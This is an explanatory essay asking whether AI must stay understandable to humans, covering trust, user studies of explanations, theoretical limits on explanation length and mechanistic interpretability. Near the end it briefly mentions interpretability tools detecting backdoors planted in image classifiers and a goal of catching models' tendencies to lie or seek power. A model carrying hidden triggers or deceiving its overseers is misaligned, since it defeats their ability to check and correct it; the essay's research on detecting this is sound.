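# Must AI systems stay understandable to humans, or is understanding only a means to correctness and trust?

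## What understanding, correctness and trust mean, and the argument that links them

Human understandability is the degree to which a person can grasp how a system works, or why it gave an output, well enough to predict, check or question it. It became a subject of AI research because the most capable systems have so little of it. Engineers train these systems on data instead of writing out their rules, and often cannot say why a system gave a particular answer. Researchers, regulators and users have mostly wanted to understand AI so that they can tell whether a system is right and how far to rely on it. If those are the only reasons, understanding is a means, and something else that achieved the same things could replace it. If people also want understanding as an end in itself, reliability alone will not replace it.

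A medical case from the mid-1990s shows what a person can gain by understanding a model. A project on cost-effective health care trained models to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of dying, which could help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. A neural network did better than logistic regression, an older method that adds up a patient's weighted features, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 (Verma and Gill, 2021). AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

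Another model consisted of readable if-then rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often, partly because doctors considered them very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care (Caruana, 2017), and partly because they tended to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent home people whom intensive care was keeping alive.

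The neural network had probably learned the same thing, but nobody could inspect it to check. The researchers might have fixed the asthma problem and still not known what else the network had learned, so they used logistic regression, where they could see the weight on asthma and change it. Years later, a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own readable curve, showed the same kind of pattern for chest pain and heart disease. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers now believe the old network had also learned those patterns, which they were unaware of in the 1990s.

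### Correctness and warranted trust

Correctness is agreement between what a system does and its specification, a statement of what the system is supposed to do that is precise enough to check it against. The specification has to come first because the same outputs can be right for one use and wrong for another, as with the pneumonia model. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know how patients fare under the care they normally get. Someone has to repair the model before it is used for decisions about treatment.

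Warranted trust, unlike mere confidence in a system, is reliance that matches how reliable the system is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines this more precisely using the idea of a "contract", a stated expectation such as "this model does not discriminate by race". A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept the risk of being wrong. That trust is warranted if it results from the model's actual ability to keep the contract.

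To apply that definition, researchers can measure how much people trust a model, make the model worse or better, and measure trust again. If trust does not change, something other than the model's quality was causing it, perhaps an attractive interface. On this account, a person can trust a good model for bad reasons and be right only by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. People misuse a system when they trust it too much, and don't use a good one when they trust it too little.

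Jacovi and Miller also separate two ways of earning warranted trust. A doctor can earn it by citing respectable studies that support a diagnosis, or by having a long history of correct diagnoses. Trust based on reasoning requires people to understand the reasoning and to have some prior idea of what good reasoning on the subject looks like. A layperson reading a small, clear decision tree about an expert subject may lack that idea and gain nothing from the tree. Trust based on a record doesn't require understanding the reasoning, but it does require grounds for thinking that the cases in the evaluation resemble future ones.

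### What there is to understand

"Understanding an AI system" can mean understanding a whole model, a single output, or a claim about the system. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about whether humans still need to understand AI.

Under the strictest standard for understanding a whole model, a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls this simulatability. Even simple types of model can fail this standard, such as a linear model with a huge number of inputs or a very deep decision tree. A looser standard is knowing which patterns a model relies on across many cases. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes an image classifier that won a well-known competition. When researchers grouped its decisions about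 horses by the parts of the picture that had mattered, they found four strategies, two of which consisted of detecting a photographer's copyright tag. The organisers had not noticed the tags, which had been in the competition's images for years.

Someone whose loan application was rejected wants only the reason for that decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this local interpretability, and they call knowledge of general patterns global interpretability. Knowing the reasons for individual decisions does not amount to knowing the general patterns. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that a divide-and-conquer approach to explanation does not show people how a trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires this knowledge.

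A regulator may not need to understand either the model or its output. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) focus on verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. One example would be "Other things being equal, this model never gives an older patient a lower risk." A person can understand that claim and the evidence for it without knowing how the model computes anything. Air passengers similarly trust an aircraft because of the technologies, laws and institutions that surround it. Brundage and colleagues add that some important claims cannot be verified. Still, proposals to do without human understanding mostly require people to understand the claim, though not the model or its output, because someone has to know what the evidence is meant to support.

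How would anyone tell whether a person understands? Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, tie understanding to abilities, to what a person can do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) turns one such ability into a number:

Explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

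One way to measure an explanation is to have people predict what the model will do on cases they have not seen, and score the explanation by how much it improves their predictions. A related measure scores it by how many more errors people repair when they have it. Under both measures, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps with something else, so using them already somewhat favours the view that understanding is a means.

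Neural networks do badly on all of this because of how engineers make them. A network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections, called weights. Each unit combines the numbers coming in, applies a simple rule and passes the result on. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and a single weight seldom corresponds to anything a person would call a reason. AlexNet, a well-known network for classifying photographs, has over 60 million weights, and current language models have billions. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, the computer scientist Jason Yosinski says that to claim some understanding of AlexNet, you would need some understanding of those 60 million numbers.

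Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside such models. Some researchers produce heatmaps of the pixels that most affected a decision. Others fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case, or work out what particular groups of units encode. The search may have to go beyond familiar ideas: *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that models form stable concepts which affect their behaviour and do not map cleanly onto human ones. (Many writers also use "interpretability" for the property of being understandable. Lipton's complaint is that they use it for several different properties without saying which.)

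### The argument that understanding is temporary

With the terms fixed, the case against a permanent requirement is short:

1. People want to understand AI systems because understanding helps them get correctness and warranted trust.
2. Other methods can supply both.
3. Understanding grows costlier as AI systems outgrow the people who study them.
4. So the requirement that AI systems stay understandable to humans is temporary.

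The conclusion needs one more assumption, which few will dispute: people should drop a means when an easier one does the same job. The premises must also hold for the same systems, which is easier to overlook. The other methods must work on the models that are too complex to understand, and success with a machine that sorts postal codes is little evidence that they will.

Lipton supplies much of the support for the first premise. The usual measures of a model require only its predictions and the right answers. Lipton infers that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something those measures leave out. Lipton finds five such things in the literature: trust, knowledge of causes, performance in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions. For example, a credit model can predict accurately for past borrowers but become less accurate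 as applicants learn to raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits, which does not improve their ability to repay. Interpretability serves as a proxy for such goals. Lipton also argues that if trust means only confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose.

Others take a similar view. Zerilli (2022) observes that most research on explainable AI treats explanation as a way for people to assess whether an automated decision is justified. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medical models as a problem only insofar as it threatens two goals, that the models generalise and that clinicians make good decisions with them.

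The first premise fails if understanding serves a purpose that remains after correctness is settled. Lipton's own list includes such purposes. A scientist may want a hypothesis about causes from a model whose predictions are already excellent, and a rejected applicant may want grounds for contesting the decision. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) considers the hard case, in which AI produces and verifies results more reliably alone than with human help. People would still have to work out what they want and make collective choices, and some would want to understand for its own sake. The premise therefore seems to fit most of the engineering literature but not the full range of reasons people have for wanting understanding. A weaker argument remains, that correctness and trust might one day stop being reasons to keep AI understandable while other reasons persist.

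The third premise, that understanding takes increasing effort, is intuitively plausible. Lipton notes that people can disagree about what counts as a "reasonable" time to step through a model, but that the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Model size has no such limit. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects explanation to become harder and perhaps intractable as models grow, but thinks this matters less than it seems to. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a frontier laboratory describes a point at which a model achieves things it could not explain to people even if it tried its best, much as nobody could get a ten-year-old to understand how a language model works. If that point comes, the problem will be worse than the premise suggests,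 because no amount of effort will let people understand what the model has done.

The premise fails wherever a readable model does the job as well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) advises using interpretable models instead. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s gave up 0.09 of AUC for a model they could read, but the later additive models appeared to match neural networks on health-care problems. *How transparency changed over time* cites a credit-risk prediction contest as another case where a simple algorithm performed competitively. These problems have a modest number of meaningful inputs, so they give little reason to expect a readable substitute for a system that writes software or proves theorems. For such systems, the better hope is that new tools, including AI ones, make large models easier to understand.

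### Naming the end

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that other methods can supply correctness and warranted trust. The philosopher Maya Krishnan gives the best-known defence of this premise in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people who complain of a black box usually want something further, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that they should name that goal and then ask what would best achieve it. Demanding interpretability from the start, she argues, makes the mistake of "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

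A bank may want to know whether its loan model discriminates by race. Its staff could study the model's internals, or they could run the model on two large, well-chosen groups of people of different races and compare how it performs, a kind of test that Jacovi and Miller describe. If the bank defines non-discrimination as equal performance, the comparison answers the question more directly, and nobody has to interpret the model's weights. *EIS II* similarly argues that for engineers, knowing that the training data has a bias, and that the model therefore probably has it too, is as legitimate an insight as a traced circuit of neurons.

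Krishnan also argues that the demand for interpretability leaves unclear whether people should understand the prediction, the process that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. A causal account of the process need not justify the prediction. Pedeferri (2021) summarizes the paper and quotes the comparison with someone who is asked for the reason behind an answer and describes their neurons firing. So a person could trace a network's whole computation and still not know whether its answer was well founded. Krishnan does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

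Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* argues that people trust one another without understanding each other's neurons, because others can justify themselves, respond to criticism and stay consistent. This is a good argument against requiring people to understand an AI system's internal mechanisms. It supports the second premise less than it seems to, because a justification works only if the listener can follow it. The article also says that internal mechanisms matter a great deal for the safety of powerful systems.

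The second premise fails if some part of correctness can be established only through understanding. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, hold that knowing why a model behaves as it does can matter as much as measuring what it does, provided interpretability becomes trustworthy enough to use. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* likens doing without theories of why models behave as they do to epidemiologists doing without genetics. The analogy is fair for the long-run progress of a field, but it does not settle how to check a particular system next month. Understanding would be especially useful if it could establish that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls that problem largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. Problems with the substitutes for understanding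 therefore do not automatically count in its favour.

### Goals that nobody has written down

Krishnan's advice works only if somebody can name the end. Doshi-Velez and Kim start from the cases where nobody fully can.

They agree that many systems need no explanation. Ad servers, postal-code sorters and aircraft collision avoidance all run without one, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem and validated the system well enough to trust it. They argue that explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason about it. An incomplete problem statement leaves out something that matters, and the omission doesn't show up in the numbers.

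They point out that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. In their other examples, a lender may want a "fair" model but be unable to define fairness completely, or may protect certain groups but miss a bias it hadn't considered. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the treatment. In such cases an explanation gives a person the chance to notice what the specification left out.

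The pneumonia model fits this account well. Its objective was to predict deaths, and the neural network did that best, but the objective didn't account for how the treatment each patient received had affected the recorded deaths. Nobody had reason to look for this omission until someone read the asthma rule. After that, it was easy to state, and a hospital could check any black box for it. The error would have improved a model's score on an ordinary test with held-out patients, because those patients had received the same treatment. An experiment that withheld the extra care from asthmatics would have exposed the error, but Caruana's lecture slides point out that collecting such data would be unethical.

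On Doshi-Velez and Kim's view, the need for human understanding shrinks only as far as people can write their goals down. They point out that researchers on privacy and on fairness have formalised their criteria and made rigorous progress "without the need for interpretability". But formalising a goal can split it into several. Jacovi and Miller note that different formal measures of fairness capture different aspects of it and that no system can satisfy them all, so someone has to choose among them. Writing specifications is hard even for ordinary software, and an AI system that takes on broader work brings more goals, which people may not write down faster than new ones arise. Understanding can stop being necessary for correctness and trust one goal at a time, as someone states each goal and finds another way to check it.

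## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

Researchers can test whether understanding helps in the way assumed in the first premise, at least for people who use a model's answers. They give one group the answers alone and another group the same answers with explanations, then count how many of the model's mistakes each group accepts.

When a model explains its answer, the person is supposed to compare the reasons with what they already know, accept the answer if the reasons make sense, and otherwise work the problem out alone. This catches errors only if the person reads the explanation, knows enough to judge it, and finds the reasons less convincing when the answer is wrong. The person must also do better than the model on the problems where they reject its answer. Experiments have found that each of these conditions can fail.

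### Reading the explanation

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants hardly looked at them. They paid people online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants saw a student's record, made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Most also got an explanation showing how much each item in the record had counted toward the suggestion. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction.

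That figure makes people look more careless than they were, because the case was easy and the AI agreed with what they had already chosen, so they had little reason to read on. People took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them, but even then they weren't good at telling its right suggestions from its wrong ones. The 283 people in the analysis switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI who got a written explanation, the figures were 77% and 73%. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the suggestions, but the AI was right 73% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting every suggestion.

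### Knowing enough to judge it

People can also study a model closely and still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple pricing model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on.

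People who saw a formula with two inputs were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so by that measure they understood it best. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs. The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

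Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had overloaded people, and two further experiments fit that explanation. Participants corrected the mistake better when they had to write down their own estimates before they saw the model. The disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly vanished when an on-screen note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, even though the note didn't explain anything about the model.

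### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Earlier studies had looked more encouraging, because people who got explanations often became more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their score.

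Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The comparison group saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, and the two together 89%, or 88% when an explanation was added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a human expert had written them.

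This average combined two effects that roughly cancelled out. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help. In some settings the content of an explanation may hardly matter. *Right, No Matter Why*, a 2023 study of health claims, found that AI advice with a bad explanation changed people's beliefs roughly as much as advice with no explanation, and that the advice itself had a much larger effect than the quality of the reasons.

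### Explanations that language models write

The explanations in these older experiments were mostly highlighted words and numerical weights. Language models generate explanations in fluent prose, which can read just as smoothly when the answer is wrong.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of them found the problems too hard to check, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

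| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their data only weakly support this. Each group had 25 people, so the rise in acceptance from 53% to 58% could easily be chance, and most of the extra answers accepted were right. The group that got no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted. Showing people arguments both for and against an answer looks most promising, since people who saw both accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but this also needs a larger study.

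People who can check an answer themselves may gain nothing from the model's reasoning. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged whether a model had solved competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The researchers then used AI models as judges to test many more answers. Among seven models from 2024 and 2025, the more accurate ones tended to give justifications that were harder to check, mainly when their answers were wrong. If human readers have the same difficulty, better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be harder to spot unless developers train models to write checkable answers.

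People seem to catch a model's errors better when they can check its explanation against something else. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which participants could open two passages of evidence. Explanations did not make them accept more wrong verdicts, and they often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result from 2025, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

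### Explanations that let people check the answer

Most of these results fit the argument in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. An account of how the model reached its answer usually doesn't let them do that.

Suppose an AI marks exit C as the way out of a maze and draws a path to it. A person can check this by following the path and looking for places where it crosses a wall. If it crosses none, the path leads out at C, whether the AI found it by a careful search or a lucky guess. Checking the path takes only as long as following it, even if finding it took a long search.

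Suppose a pricing model values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $1.55 million and shows its weights: $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each of 500 square feet. The sum is correct, and the explanation is faithful, meaning it describes what the model really computes. But a buyer who checks the sum doesn't learn what the apartment would sell for. To judge that, the buyer would have to know how much a third bathroom adds to the price of a one-bedroom apartment, and someone who knows that would have little need for the model.

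Fok and Weld describe two ways such explanations mislead people. An explanation can give a sensible reason for a wrong answer. For example, if a film review praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible, highlighting the praise makes "positive" look like the right answer. An explanation can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and then the person may reject the answer, or has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time.

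In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested 731 people on mazes with an AI's help. They measured overreliance, which is how often people accept a wrong answer. The AI picked one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall. Drawing the path on the maze made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but giving the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") did not. Both versions contained the same information, so the benefit came from the drawn path being easier to check.

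People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues infer that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and that overreliance is not inevitable. In one version the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. However, a program that can detect where the path crosses a wall could also reject the answer by itself.

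Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from published studies. They judged that only five involved an explanation that let people verify the AI's answer. Those were also the only five in which they credit explanations with helping people and AI together outperform either alone. They classified the explanations after the studies had reported their results, which weakens this evidence.

If their diagnosis is right, even an inaccurate AI is useful when its answers are easy to check. In one of their examples, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy. The AI is only 10% accurate, but its explanations always let the person tell whether an answer is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and sorts the remaining images alone, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

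Many questions have no explanation that lets a person verify the answer. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but one broken path doesn't show that the maze has no exit. A path to one exit doesn't show that this exit is the nearest, unless the person also sees the shortest paths to the others. People often demand explanations when a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default, but nothing the model displays can confirm the prediction at the time, because the outcome depends partly on future events.

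### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how much scores vary within the groups. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. The experiments varied widely, so explanations may still help in some settings and harm in others.

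Vaccaro and colleagues also found that where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, but where the AI was better, letting people overrule it gave worse results than using the AI alone. In one experiment on classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With the same set-up for detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. They suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust themselves. If so, users will get worse at catching errors as models overtake them, even if the explanations don't get worse.

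In October 2026, the same researchers published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, though the paper reports no matching gain over the better of the two. This is some evidence in favour of explanations, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the gains could arise because explanations make people agree more often with a stronger AI.

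For end users who judge one answer at a time, the first premise therefore holds only in a narrow form. Explanations reliably help them catch errors when they make the answer easy to check. The user then has to understand the task, such as the rule that a path may not cross a wall, but not the model. A user can also accept a mistake without having judged badly. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. It would be sensible for that person to accept all of the AI's answers, although most of these studies would count accepting the rare mistake as overreliance. That person needs good evidence of the AI's accuracy more than an explanation.

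### Explanations for people who can change the model

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* concedes, citing Spillner and colleagues, that explanations do not reliably improve users' performance. But it argues that researchers should judge an explanation by the actions it improves, and that users are only one audience. Developers can use explanations to change the training data or the model, engineers can use them to decide which cases to send elsewhere, and auditors can use them to enforce rules, including laws that require explanations. Fok and Weld likewise limit their claim to single decisions and expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and audits.

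The pneumonia model shows why the audience matters. Researchers could see from the asthma rule that the model was unsafe for deciding admissions, but the rule would not have helped a doctor predict whether a particular patient would die. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives more recent examples. Researchers in robot learning identified the harmful training demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. In a competition on image classifiers, interpretability tools helped people detect 49% of the backdoors, or hidden triggers planted in a model.

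These results are better than those of most user studies, though half of the backdoors still went unnoticed. The paper also recommends that interpretability researchers compare their methods with ordinary ones, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, the ordinary methods often did better.

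## Whether human-readable explanations can keep up with growing models

Developers and auditors can use an explanation only if someone can make it both accurate and short enough to follow. According to the third premise of the argument that understanding is temporary, this gets harder as AI systems outgrow the people who study them. There is now a proof of something close to this for explanations that leave nothing out. Researchers disagree about whether it holds for explanations that leave a lot out, and one leading group changed its mind in 2025.

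### A limit on complete explanations

Suppose a model answers *n* yes-or-no questions. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers, but explanations of *k* bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them. For every pattern to have its own explanation, *k* must be at least *n*, so the explanation is at least as long as the list of answers. Letting the length vary hardly helps, because fewer than one pattern in a thousand has an explanation more than ten bits shorter than the list.

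An explanation can stay short when the answers it covers follow a rule. If the questions are whether each number from one to a billion is even, one sentence covers all the answers. If they are yes-or-no questions about a billion unrelated facts, a complete explanation needs about a billion bits, which would take roughly three months to read without sleep.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more general result that also covers systems whose outputs are partly random, such as language models and image generators. They show that four conditions cannot all hold:

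- **The environment is complex.** Let *C(y|x)* be the length of the shortest program that produces the right output *y* from the input *x*, a quantity called conditional Kolmogorov complexity. In a complex environment it is large on average.
- **The model performs well.** Let *Q(y|x)* be the probability that the model gives to the right output. A good model makes this high, so −log *Q(y|x)* is small.
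- **The explanation is completely faithful.** A fixed program can read the explanation and calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.
- **The explanation is interpretable.** Nobody has a good mathematical definition of this, so Suzuki and Wang use only one thing it requires, which is that the explanation be short.

If *L* is the length of the explanation in bits, then

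−log *Q(y|x)* + *L* + 2 log(*L* + 1) ≥ *C(y|x)* + *c*

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program for the right output, *y*. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to give likely outputs short codes and unlikely outputs long ones, much as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. The code for *y* takes about −log *Q(y|x)* bits. A fixed decoding program can reproduce *y* from the explanation and this code. The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation ends, and the constant accounts for the decoder. Together these parts form a program for *y*, so their total length must be at least that of the shortest such program.

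For example, suppose the shortest program for a correct answer is 10,000 bits long and the model's code for that answer is 1,000 bits. Ignoring the small terms, the explanation needs at least 9,000 bits. If training improves the model and shortens the code to 500 bits, the minimum rises to 9,500 bits. So better predictions raise the minimum length of a complete explanation, up to the complexity of the task. A bigger model that predicts no better doesn't raise the minimum, because the inequality doesn't include the number of parameters.

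The assumption that interpretable explanations are short seems safe. A model's code and weights are already a completely faithful explanation of it, but Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading nonstop for a year would get through only about 4 billion bits. A model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has 16 billion bits in the usual format. A long text can be easy to follow if it is repetitive, like "01" written a million times, but such a text has a short equivalent, which the theorem also rules out.

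The assumption about complexity is harder to check, because nobody can calculate *C(y|x)* for a realistic task. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that tasks such as writing are complex in this sense. Their evidence is that no one got a computer to write well until very large models came along.

The result is also weaker than it sounds. A program can always produce an output by containing it verbatim, so *C(y|x)* is never much more than the length of the output. The shortest explanation of a model's behaviour on one prompt is therefore at most about as long as the response, which a person can easily read. For a model that answers yes or no, the minimum length is close to zero. The limit becomes serious only for an explanation of the whole model. If a billion questions count as a single input, the explanation has to account for a billion answers at once, as in the counting argument.

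Almost nobody needs a completely faithful explanation. The pneumonia researchers needed to know what their model did with asthma, not the exact probability of every output on every input. Suzuki and Wang themselves conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. In some cases people could also accept a simpler model that performs worse. An explanation that a machine checks and no person reads can be much longer. Suzuki and Wang leave open how short an explanation could be if it were only mostly faithful, which is the question that matters for the third premise.

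### Whether there is something simple to find

A partial explanation is useful if a few comprehensible mechanisms account for most of what a model does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the belief that such mechanisms exist. The strong form of the principle holds that humans can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which nobody has yet defined. Both also assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

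The principle is false if models rely heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but which no explanation could convey to a human. A model may use many concepts that people don't have, but the ones people could learn with effort are not alien.

One reason for optimism is that models generalise, meaning they do well on cases they weren't trained on. A model trained on random labels can memorise them, but it learns nothing that carries over to new cases. A model that generalises has picked up regularities in the world, and a regularity can be described more briefly than the cases it covers. Recording a pendulum's position over an hour takes a long table, but an equation and a starting point are enough to reproduce the table.

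This shows that a shorter description exists, but not that a person could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file doesn't usually make it easier to understand. They say they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They claim that interpretability research depends on at least the weak form, and that a convincing argument against it should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

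The principle and the impossibility result can both be true. A model might apply a handful of comprehensible methods to a billion facts, and a person could understand the methods without learning the facts, just as a person can understand how a library is organised without reading the books. This would be enough for many purposes, but not for someone who needed to know that the model contained no instructions for making a weapon.

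So far the best evidence comes from very small networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a line of work on networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things like the rotations of a shape. A 2023 paper proposed an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned. A 2024 paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third paper argued that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. Optimists can point out that the networks had a structure and people found it, but this took three attempts on toy networks doing well-understood mathematics, and after the first attempt there was no obvious sign that anything was missing.

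Several explanations can also fit the same behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against moving from "a circuit that produces this behaviour" to "the circuit that causes it", because other circuits (groups of connected parts of the network that together carry out some step) can usually produce the same outputs. An auditor who finds and disables one circuit for a behaviour can't assume that the behaviour is gone.

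### The dispute over ambitious interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes internally, step by step. For several years its most ambitious goal was to reverse-engineer whole models.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for pressing on with interpretability research and described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, a check that would very probably reveal flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

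The essay's optimism rests on recent progress with features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Most single units in a language model respond to many unrelated things, because the model represents more concepts than it has units. Researchers can partly separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, including one for genres of music that express discontent.

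Researchers could also trace some circuits. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a feature for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce the answer "Austin". But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them. Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions.

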